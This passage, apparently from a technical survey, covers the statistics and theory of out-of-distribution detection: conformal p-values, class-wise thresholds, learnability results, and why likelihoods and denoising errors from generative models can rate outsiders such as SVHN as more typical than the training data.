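Suppose first that there are no ties. By exchangeability, the test score is equally likely to hold each of the n + 1 ranks. The p-value is at most α exactly when the test score is among the m largest, where m is α(n + 1) rounded down. Hence

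P(p ≤ α) = m / (n + 1) ≤ α

Ties can only raise the p-value, because the formula counts calibration scores equal to s, so the bound still holds.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A detector that returned random scores would also have a 5% false alarm rate, but it would catch only 5% of out-of-distribution inputs.

Exchangeability fails when the scoring function is fitted to the calibration examples but not to the test input. *MMDCP* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) scores an input by a simplified Mahalanobis distance to each class and computes its p-values against the same examples used to estimate the class means and variances. The paper acknowledges that this breaks exchangeability. It proves the exact bound only for a version that uses the true means and variances, and shows that the p-values based on estimates approach those based on the true values under regularity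 conditions.

The difference can be large when a class has few training examples and many features. Suppose a class has 20 training examples and 1,000 independent, normally distributed features. A new member of the class then scores about 24% higher on average than the training examples, whose scores vary by only about 4%. Almost every new member would score higher than all 20 training examples and get p = 1/21, so a 5% test would reject it.

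Holding out a calibration set prevents this but leaves fewer examples for training. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, describe an alternative that uses all the data. It adds the test input to the class, refits the scoring function and ranks all n + 1 scores. The bound holds because the fit treats every example alike, but each test input requires a new fit for every class.

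### Guarantees for a single calibration set

The bound above is an average over possible calibration sets. A single detector uses only one set, so its threshold may be too low or too high. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result to describe this variation. If scores have a continuous distribution, the false alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(m, n + 1 − m) distribution, with m as defined above.

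For n = 99 and α = 0.05, the false alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 8%, and one in forty gives a rate above 10%. The standard deviation divided by the mean is about 1/√(nα), so halving this ratio takes four times as many examples. Small values of α need especially large calibration sets. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 examples and a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate could easily exceed 1.5%.

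They also construct adjusted p-values with a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the false alarm rate is at most α for every α simultaneously. The adjustment replaces each rank with an upper confidence limit on the share of in-distribution inputs that would score at least as high. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Because the limits all hold simultaneously, a user can compare all possible thresholds before choosing one without invalidating the guarantee.

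### False discoveries among many inputs

Most rejections can be wrong even when the false alarm rate is limited, as in the earlier example where only about one in eight was correct. The expected share of rejections that are wrong is called the false discovery rate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate by setting the threshold using all the test inputs together. For M inputs, it finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/M, and rejects the r inputs with the smallest p-values. The standard proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores are unusually low, every test input looks stranger. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is positive in a sense that keeps the procedure valid. Averaged over calibration sets, the false discovery rate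 is at most α times the share of test inputs that are in-distribution.

The limit on small p-values matters more here. With 10,000 inputs, α = 0.1 and 999 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the condition cannot hold for any r below 100, and the procedure rejects either no inputs or at least 100.

Some other ways of combining p-values fail. Fisher's test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any out-of-distribution inputs. When the batch and the calibration set are both large and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time.

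Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and adjusted p-values on seven data sets, using an isolation forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector that is not a generative model. Outsiders made up 10% of each test set, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. The table gives results for four of the data sets. "Unlucky" is the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across repeated splits of the data.

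| Data set | Ordinary: unlucky rate | Ordinary: outsiders caught | Adjusted: unlucky rate | Adjusted: outsiders caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The stronger guarantee reduced detections only slightly on the credit card data but eliminated most of them on the digits. On ALOI, both versions met their target but detected practically nothing.

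### One threshold for all classes or one for each

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and each member is scored by its own class's model. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 for A, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.4 for B. A single threshold that rejects the highest 5% of the pooled scores rejects 10% of B, because almost no member of A scores that high. That threshold is 2 + 1.28 × 0.4 ≈ 2.51. Separate 5% thresholds are 1 + 1.645 × 0.2 ≈ 1.33 for A and 2 + 1.645 × 0.4 ≈ 2.66 for B.

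| | One threshold (2.51) | One per class (1.33 and 2.66) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among members of A | Almost none | 5% |
| False alarms among members of B | 10% | 5% |
| False alarms overall, equal classes | 5% | 5% |
| False alarms overall, 90% from B | 9% | 5% |
| Outsider scoring 2.0 under A and 3.0 under B | Accepted | Rejected |

The outsider's score is five standard deviations above A's mean. The pooled threshold accepts it because B's higher scores make the threshold too high for A.

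The fourth row shows the effect of label shift, a change in how common the classes are. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class for this reason in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). In their simulations, the overall false-alarm rate moves further from 5% as the class mix changes more. They also point out that an attacker could overwhelm reviewers by sending many inputs from a class with frequent false alarms.

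As with raw distances, choosing the closest class by raw score can assign an input to a class that rejects it even though another would accept it. Converting each score into a p-value for its own class and choosing the class with the largest p-value avoids this. For example, a member of B that scores 2.4 under B and 2.2 under A is closer to A by raw score, but its p-value is about 0.16 under B and practically zero under A. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the formula, which is the conformal p-value above with the nₖ calibration examples of class k instead of all n.

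Setting a separate threshold for each class requires a larger calibration set. At α = 0.05, each class needs at least 19 examples, or 19,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Even then, the false alarm rate varies widely between classes. With 19 examples, the threshold is their largest score, and the chance that a class has a false alarm rate above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. About 135 of the 1,000 classes would therefore have more than twice the intended rate, even though the average would still be 5%.

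### Rejecting an input only when every class rejects it

A detector with K class models runs K tests on each input. Running many tests normally requires a correction, since each test adds a chance of a false alarm. No correction is needed if the detector rejects an input only when all K tests reject it.

To see why, let x be a member of class y, and let pₖ be its p-value for class k. If every class rejects x, then class y in particular rejects it. Therefore

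P(p₁ ≤ α, …, p_K ≤ α | y) ≤ P(p_y ≤ α | y) ≤ α

The first step holds regardless of how the tests depend on each other, and the second is the conformal bound for class y. The result holds for each class separately, so it also holds for any mixture of them. The tests for the other classes can only reduce false alarms, by accepting a member of y that the test for y would have rejected.

Guan and Tibshirani's BCOPS and the method of Lin and colleagues both use this rule and return the set of all classes that accept the input. An empty set flags the input as out-of-distribution, a single label classifies it, and several labels mean that it is ambiguous.

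But an outsider also gets K chances to pass. If it passes each test independently with probability q, the detector accepts it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K

For q = 0.01, this probability is 9.6% with 10 classes, 63% with 100 and more than 99.9% with 1,000. To keep it to 5% with 100 classes, q would have to be about 0.0005. In practice the tests are seldom independent, because the class models' scores are related. The probability can then lie anywhere between the largest single passing probability and the sum of all of them.

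The same effect weakens Oza and Patel's threshold. They estimate how often a single wrong label gives a small error, but at test time the detector takes the smallest error over all labels, so it accepts out-of-distribution inputs more often than their formula predicts.

A separate classifier can pick the class, so that each input faces only that class's test instead of all K. A member of class y is then rejected only if its own test rejects it or the classifier picks another class. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of that class, the false alarm rate is at most 5% + 2% = 7%. An outsider has only one chance to pass, and if the choice of class is independent of the test result, it passes with probability 0.01 in the example above. A detector that picks the class whose model fits best does not get this benefit, because that class is the one most likely to accept the input.

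Another weakness of separate density thresholds, Guan and Tibshirani point out, is that they ignore the differences between classes. Suppose two classes follow normal distributions in ten dimensions, with centres four standard deviations apart in one dimension and identical in the other nine. A rule that picks the closer centre misclassifies only 2.3% of inputs. But the 95% region around one centre contains about a fifth of the other class, because variation in the nine shared dimensions makes the region wide.

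BCOPS replaces the density of class k with its ratio to the density of the incoming test inputs. It learns this ratio by training a classifier to separate examples of class k from unlabelled test inputs, which can provide information about outsiders that in-distribution data alone cannot. If outsiders are common among the test inputs, the ratio falls where they are concentrated, which makes the test more sensitive to them. The conformal ranking still preserves the false alarm bound.

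### Why in-distribution data cannot bound the miss rate

Let R be the set of inputs that a detector accepts. Calibration can show that R contains at least 95% of in-distribution inputs, but it can't show how many out-of-distribution inputs R contains. The miss rate is 100% if R contains all of them and 0% if it contains none. The training and calibration data would be the same in both cases, so no calculation from those data can distinguish them.

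Jaziri and colleagues restate a 2021 result by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. If different inputs can receive the same score, then, apart from exceptional cases, some other distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the in-distribution data. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate then catches only 5% of inputs from that other distribution.

For example, suppose the in-distribution inputs follow N(0, 1), the out-of-distribution inputs are absolute values of draws from N(0, 1), and the score is the distance from 0. The score then has the same distribution for both groups, so no threshold on it can separate them. A score that treats positive inputs as suspicious could partly separate them, but nothing in the in-distribution data gives a reason to choose it.

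### When detection is learnable

A bound on misses therefore needs assumptions about how outsiders differ from known inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to study which assumptions are enough in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* A learner is given n labelled in-distribution examples and chooses a rule from a fixed set H. Each rule assigns an input to a known class or rejects it. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, the expected loss of the chosen rule approaches the lowest loss available in H, at a common rate for every pair of in-distribution and outsider distributions under consideration.

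If all pairs are allowed, detection is not learnable for any H that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting, because known inputs and outsiders can overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and outsiders evenly over the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the best rule is to reject if outsiders make up more than half of all inputs and to accept if they make up less. The training data are identical in both cases, so no learner can approach the best rule in both.

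Forbidding overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable when all of the following conditions hold:

- For every possible input, H contains at least one rule that rejects it.
- H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule in H can accept.

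In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible. Common neural networks satisfy the first two conditions, and the third holds when the inputs can take infinitely many values.

The paper also proves that, for fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of MNIST's size. With one known class, H must contain nearly every way of dividing these images into accepted and rejected, which no practical network can provide.

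Restricting the distributions gives more useful results. If there are only finitely many possible in-distribution sources and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when H meets a compatibility condition: for each source, it must contain a single rule that is nearly the best available both on known inputs and on every kind of OOD input that may accompany that source. Detection is also learnable for far-OOD inputs, which are separated from the known data by a minimum distance, if H is suitable and the input space is closed and bounded. Fang and colleagues leave open the theory for near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with the known classes.

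*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition by letting the required number of examples depend on the unknown distribution, and it allows every possible rule. Even so, a lack of overlap between known inputs and outsiders does not guarantee that a detector can be learned. Suppose known inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1 except for one missing number, and every outsider equals that number. A detector cannot identify the missing number from any finite sample. To be sure of rejecting it, the detector would have to reject almost everything it has not seen. If a share π of inputs are outsiders, no detector can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) in all such cases. For π = 0.1 this is 9%, while accepting everything gives an error of 10%.

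This example also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper, that a finite VC dimension would be enough if H contained a perfect rule. The table summarizes what Garov and Chaudhuri proved under stronger assumptions. In every row, known inputs and outsiders do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distribution | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
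|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap | Yes | Yes, if the known data lie in a region of limited size |
| A density that changes no faster than a known rate, for either known inputs or outsiders | Yes | Yes, if the known data lie in a region of limited size |
| Known inputs fill a convex region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and known inputs have a density | Yes | No |

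With a known gap τ, their learner accepts any input within distance τ of a training example. It never accepts an out-of-distribution input, and its false alarm rate falls as the training examples cover more of the in-distribution region. A calibrated threshold gives the opposite guarantee, since it limits false alarms but not misses. But covering the region can take an enormous sample. For example, covering a 20-dimensional cube of side 1 takes more than a million balls of radius 0.25.

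When the density of the known inputs changes slowly, the learner estimates that density and accepts inputs where it is high enough. A class-model detector uses the same strategy, so the theorem gives conditions under which that strategy works. Because the density must fall gradually to zero, few known inputs lie close to the outsiders, and a low threshold can separate the two groups. In high dimensions, however, the learner may need a very large sample to estimate the density accurately enough.

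The negative theorems concern guarantees across whole families of distributions. A particular detector can still work well on a particular kind of out-of-distribution input. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks may have favourable properties that the worst cases lack.

### What happens when in-distribution data drift

All the false alarm bounds assume that new in-distribution inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. If a new scanner makes every digit slightly fainter, their scores may rise even though they are still in-distribution digits. In the earlier example, suppose the mean score of class A rises by one standard deviation, from 1.0 to 1.2. At the old threshold of 1.33, its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%.

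Setting a separate threshold for each class protects against changes in the class mix but not against changes within a class. Guan and Tibshirani's model likewise allows the known classes to become more or less common and a new class of outliers to appear, but it assumes that each known class keeps its distribution.

Under any drift, a fixed threshold's false alarm rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This bound is rarely usable because the total variation distance is hard to estimate for images.

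If the change is known, weights can restore the guarantee. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, cites extensions of conformal p-values to covariate shift, including work by Tibshirani and others from 2019. Let w(x) be the density of x among new in-distribution inputs divided by its density among old ones. The weighted p-value is

p = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) 1{sᵢ ≥ s}] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ)]

where both sums run over the calibration examples and 1{sᵢ ≥ s} is 1 if sᵢ reaches s and 0 otherwise. With all weights equal to 1, it reduces to the ordinary formula.

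Estimating w is difficult because a practitioner would normally compare the calibration set with recent inputs, which may include outsiders. An outsider unlike any calibration example would then get a very large weight. Since w(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, the p-value would be close to 1 and the detector would accept the outsider. Unless someone checks the recent inputs, the correction cannot separate a new class from a known class that has changed.

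Collecting a new calibration set removes the need for weights, but the new set needs the same check. Suppose 100 of 999 new calibration examples are outsiders, and they have the 100 highest scores. A 5% threshold is then the 50th-highest score, so about half of future outsiders of that kind will pass.

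## Theory: why a generative model can accept an outsider

A likelihood threshold misses an outsider if a class model assigns it a density at least as high as those of ordinary class members. Until 2018, researchers widely expected a good generative model to assign outsiders lower densities. Experiments on images then showed that a model can assign densities this high to almost every image in a dataset from outside its training distribution.

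### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to compute the likelihood of SVHN images of house numbers. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and tested it on MNIST digits. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

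| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model's density for a typical house-number image was therefore around 2³³⁰⁰ times its density for a typical test photograph.

The same thing happened with a VAE, with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and with Glow trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the result, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. But a model trained on SVHN did not give a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

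Glow's log-density is the sum of two terms: the log-density of the transformed input, and a correction for how much the transformation stretches volume around that input. The volume term at first seemed responsible. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a version in which this term is the same for every input, and house numbers still had the higher likelihood. For that version they approximated the log-density by a quadratic around a mean that both datasets share:

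E_ood[log p(x)] − E_id[log p(x)] ≈ ½ tr[H (Σ_ood − Σ_id)]

Here H contains the second derivatives of the model's log-density, and the two Σ terms are the covariances of the datasets. The log-density of this flow curves downwards from the mean, so data closer to the mean have higher likelihoods. SVHN's pixels have roughly the same average values as CIFAR-10's but smaller variances in all three colour channels. The formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters are.

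The approximation is crude, and the derivation covers only this restricted flow, but it led to a testable prediction that reducing the variance of pixel values raises the likelihood. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, did raise the likelihood of both datasets. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Diffusion models have this problem too. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, trained both Glow and a diffusion model on each of four image datasets. A model's ranking of the datasets by likelihood depended surprisingly little on which one it was trained on. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, report AUROCs close to chance for diffusion likelihoods, 0.545 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the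 outsiders, and 0.481 with CIFAR-100 as the known data.

### High density without typical inputs

A high density for outsiders does not always mean that the model is wrong. Take a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, whose log-density is

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − 500 log 2π

The squared length ‖x‖² of a sample is a sum of 1,000 squared standard normal values, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √2000, or about 45. The origin has a squared length of 0, so the density there is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times the density at a typical sample. Yet the chance of drawing a sample with a squared length below 500 is less than 10⁻⁴¹. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the region near the origin has almost no volume compared with the shell where the samples lie.

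A one-sided threshold that accepts 95% of samples accepts every squared length up to about 1,075, while a two-sided test with the same acceptance rate accepts squared lengths from about 914 to 1,090.

| Input | Squared length | One-sided threshold | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | About 1,000 | Accept | Accept |
| Origin | 0 | Accept | Reject |
| Sample from a normal with variance 0.8 | About 800 | Accept | Reject |
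| Sample from a normal with variance 1.25 | About 1,250 | Reject | Reject |
| Vector with every coordinate equal to 1 | 1,000 | Accept | Accept |

The row with variance 0.8 resembles the house numbers, which have the same mean as the known data but less spread. A one-sided threshold accepts almost all such inputs, even with a perfect model of the known data.

The two-sided test is a typicality test. A group of N inputs belongs to the typical set if

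|H + (1/N) Σ log p(xₙ)| ≤ ε

where H is now the entropy of the distribution, which equals its average negative log-density, and ε is a tolerance. For a single input, the OOD score is |log p(x) + H|. Practitioners estimate H from held-out in-distribution examples. Ranking this score against a calibration set gives the same bound on false alarms as before.

Nalisnick and several of the same colleagues proposed the test in their 2019 paper on typicality. Jiang, Sun and Yu later tried it with RealNVP, another normalizing flow, in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the test detected groups of five SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.89 and groups of ten with 0.95. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and celebrity faces as outsiders, the AUROCs were only 0.42 and 0.46. The log-likelihoods of the faces were, if anything,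 closer to the training average than those of CIFAR-100's own test images. The test also requires inputs that arrive together from one source, so it doesn't suit a system that must decide on each input separately.

The last row of the table shows another weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that typicality depends on which property one measures. The average of a sample's coordinates is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A test on that average would accept the origin but reject the vector of ones, whose average is 32 standard deviations from 0, and the data give no reason to prefer a test on length.

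A detector with one model per class has the same problem for each class. Suppose class k follows a normal distribution with mean μₖ and variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions. The input μₖ has a higher likelihood under the model of class k than any real member does, so the detector assigns it to that class and accepts it. For raw images, μₖ is the blurred average of the class.

Two-sided tests can fix this, but it matters how one combines them. Suppose the means of two classes are a squared distance of 1,000 apart. The mean of class 1 fails the two-sided test for class 1 but passes the test for class 2, because members of class 2 also lie at that distance from its mean. A rule that rejects an input only when it fails every class's test would therefore accept the mean of class 1. Testing the input only against its closest class avoids this error.

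### Densities depend on how the data are represented

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests. The same object can have many equivalent numerical descriptions. If an invertible function f converts the description x into z = f(x), the densities satisfy

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

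The determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, and let z = x⁴. The conversion loses no information, but it reverses the ranking of two inputs:

| Input | Density of x | Density of z |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.62 |

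A threshold that rejects the 5% of samples with the lowest density rejects values of x below 0.22 in the first description and above 0.975 in the second.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, changing a single coordinate of the description can give every input any chosen density, as long as the densities stay above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a conversion can also swap the densities of a familiar input and an outsider while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests are also vulnerable, because a suitable conversion makes the distribution uniform, and every input then has exactly the average log-density. They conclude that a detector with a perfect model should make the same decisions under any continuous invertible conversion, and that density thresholds do not meet this requirement.

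The effect can be large for ordinary conversions too. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The log-likelihood shifted by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. For comparison, the log-likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2018 experiment was 1.075 bits per dimension.

For a given input, converting to another representation divides the density under every class by the same factor, so the class with the highest likelihood stays the same. The result of comparing that likelihood with the threshold can change, because the factor differs from one input to the next.

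One reply is that the failures on images come from badly estimated densities. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, whose impossibility result appears in the previous section, assume that known inputs and outsiders do not overlap. An outsider then has a true density of zero, which stays zero under any conversion, so a perfect model would catch it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the two overlap. They are correct, but a house number far from every photograph would still have an extremely small true density in pixel space. Estimation error therefore probably explains much of the failure on SVHN, though Le Lan and Dinh's theorems show that removing it would not be enough in general.

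Dauncey and colleagues offer a score that meets the invariance requirement. Taking logarithms in the formula above gives

log p_Z(f(x)) = log p_X(x) − log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The last term does not contain the model's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient with respect to them. The size of that gradient shows how strongly a training step on x would change the model, and it should be small for inputs like those the model has learned. They measured it separately for each layer because its size differs by orders of magnitude between layers. Their detector beat the typicality test for most combinations of model and datasets. They caution that the network's design still builds in assumptions about which inputs are similar.

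### Likelihood ratios and image complexity

Dividing one density by another also cancels the volume factor. A likelihood-ratio detector uses a second generative model, called the background model, and the score

o(x) = log p_bg(x) − log p(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the best possible score if p_bg is the true distribution of outsiders. Choosing a background model therefore means guessing how outsiders are distributed, and leaving it out amounts to guessing that they are distributed uniformly.

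Ren and others proposed in 2019 to train the background model on copies of the training images in which randomly chosen pixels are replaced by uniform noise. Both models should then assign inflated likelihoods to simple images, and taking the ratio should cancel the inflation. This works only if the noise destroys what distinguishes the known classes but preserves the general appearance that inflates the likelihood. Dauncey and colleagues add that in practice the method is not invariant to how the data are represented, because noise that is uniform in one representation is not uniform in another.

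Serrà and others suggested using an ordinary image compressor instead, in work from 2020. Their score is

o(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the number of bits in the compressed image. A code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so the compressor acts as the background model. The implicit guess is that outsiders follow the compressor's distribution, in which any particular simple image is more probable than any particular complex one.

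*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (Cai and Li, 2022) compares these scores using CIFAR-10 as the known data. The table shows AUROCs for Glow and for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN.

| Model and score | SVHN (house numbers) | MNIST (digits) | LSUN (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, plain likelihood | 0.070 | 0.001 | 0.890 |
| Glow, likelihood ratio | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.730 |
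| Glow, complexity correction | 0.883 | 0.858 | 0.213 |
| PixelCNN++, plain likelihood | 0.129 | 0.000 | 0.852 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood ratio | 0.949 | 0.092 | 0.785 |
| PixelCNN++, complexity correction | 0.737 | 0.967 | 0.640 |

With Glow, the complexity correction largely fixed detection of house numbers and digits but ruined detection of scenes. A complex image has a long code, and subtracting a large L(x) makes the image look familiar. Random noise, for example, hardly compresses, and with a VAE the corrected score detected it with an AUROC of only 0.167. The correction did not help diffusion likelihoods. In Javid and colleagues' comparison over 12 pairs of datasets, it lowered the average AUROC from 0.584 to 0.576.

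A detector with class models needs a background that extends beyond the known classes. If the background is the mixture of those classes, the ratio for class k becomes

p(x | k) / Σⱼ p(j) p(x | j) = p(k | x) / p(k)

This is the ordinary class probability divided by the frequency of the class, so it hides outsiders just as a classifier's confidence does.

### When a denoiser rebuilds outsiders better

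Reconstruction error avoids likelihoods, but it can also make outsiders look more typical than known inputs. Javid and colleagues derive an exact condition for when this happens in diffusion models. Let x_t = αx + βε be a noisy version of the input x, where ε is standard normal noise. The denoiser with the lowest average squared error on in-distribution data returns the mean of all clean inputs that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability given x_t. The OOD score is this denoiser's reconstruction error on x.

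On in-distribution inputs, the average score equals the uncertainty that remains about x once x_t is known. On outsiders, one can compare the denoiser with a second one that is ideal for the outsiders. The average score is then the uncertainty that even this second denoiser leaves, plus the average squared difference between the outputs of the two. Subtracting gives

average score of outsiders − average score of ID inputs = B + M

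B = E_ood[tr Cov_ood(x | x_t)] − E_id[tr Cov_id(x | x_t)]

M = (β⁴/α²) E_ood‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖²

Here p_t and q_t are the densities of noisy in-distribution inputs and noisy outsiders. B is how much harder outsiders are to denoise than in-distribution inputs when each group has its own ideal denoiser, so it is negative if outsiders are easier. M is the penalty for using the in-distribution denoiser on outsiders, and it is never negative. The order inverts exactly when B is negative and larger in size than M, because outsiders are then so much easier to denoise that the penalty does not make up the difference.

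A one-dimensional case shows both outcomes. Let in-distribution inputs follow N(0, 1) and outsiders follow N(0, v), and add noise with variance 1. The in-distribution denoiser halves the noisy value, and its average squared error on in-distribution inputs is 0.5.

| Quantity | v = 0.25 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error on outsiders | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Difficulty term B | −0.30 | 0.30 |
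| Mismatch term M | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Difference in average score | −0.19 | 0.75 |

Outsiders with smaller variance than the known inputs get lower error, so a threshold accepts them more readily. As with likelihood, inputs close to the mean score better.

Javid and colleagues then measured both terms on real images, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known data and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as the outsiders. This required an additional denoiser, trained on SVHN, that the detector does not use. The SVHN images were easier to denoise, and the mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, so they fit the model better than the known data did. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed difference.

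These were the two most strongly inverted pairs in the benchmark, but other ways of scoring reconstructions can do better on them. DDPM-OOD, an earlier detector that rebuilds images from several noise levels, had an AUROC of 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. DUO combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are to small changes in the input, using settings chosen from in-distribution data. It reached 0.986 on the same pair.

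### Better models and worse detection

If outsiders can score well under an accurate model, improving the model need not improve detection. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known inputs from N(0, 1), outsiders from N(2, 1), and a model N(μ, 1) with an adjustable mean. The model describes the known inputs best at μ = 0, where the score depends on the distance from 0 and the AUROC is 0.855. Moving μ far below zero makes the model useless as a description of the known inputs, but the score then increases with x, and the AUROC rises to 0.921.

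That gain depends on knowing where the outsiders are. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, the bad model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the accurate model's would still be 0.855. Someone with only in-distribution data has no reason to prefer either direction. The example shows that accuracy and detection are different goals, but it does not give a better way to choose the model.

Their tests on real data include a detector of the kind discussed here. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes from ImageNet images, using the class mean and a covariance estimated from the training data. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. The likelihood of in-distribution data fell, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar photographs from other classes,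 rose at every step. A plausible reason is that the estimated covariance gives great weight to directions in which the known classes vary little, and outsiders need not differ in those directions.

Li and colleagues also trained RealNVP models of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that fit the faces worst detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the likelihood on faces rose. Jiang and colleagues also found that better flow models were not always better detectors.

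For a more recent architecture, they used the Diffusion Transformer, trained to generate ImageNet pictures, and scored images by its denoising loss. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. The model often rebuilt noisy textures accurately even though it had not trained on the texture dataset, which fits Javid and colleagues' account of inputs that are easy to denoise.

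A density model can also capture more detail than the task needs. Li and colleagues imagine known data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds will then give a typical dog a hundredth of the density of a typical cat, even if the aim is only to detect other animals. Setting separate thresholds for dogs and cats corrects for this particular difference.

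### What conditioning on the class repairs

Conditioning on the class helps most with inputs that fall between classes. In the earlier example, the classes are N(0, 1) and N(6, 1). A single Gaussian fitted to both has mean 3 and variance 10, so it gives its highest density to x = 3, a value that neither class is likely to produce. With a separate model for each class, x = 3 is three standard deviations from both means, and both models reject it.

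Javid and colleagues analyse a similar case for denoisers. The known data lie on two parallel sheets, and the outsiders lie on the plane halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an input came from, so a single denoiser averages the two and returns a point near the middle. It therefore rebuilds outsiders better than known inputs. If each sheet is a class with its own denoiser, each denoiser returns points on its own sheet, and the outsiders have the larger error at every noise level. But if the two sheets are two styles within one class, that class's denoiser still rebuilds outsiders better under heavy noise.

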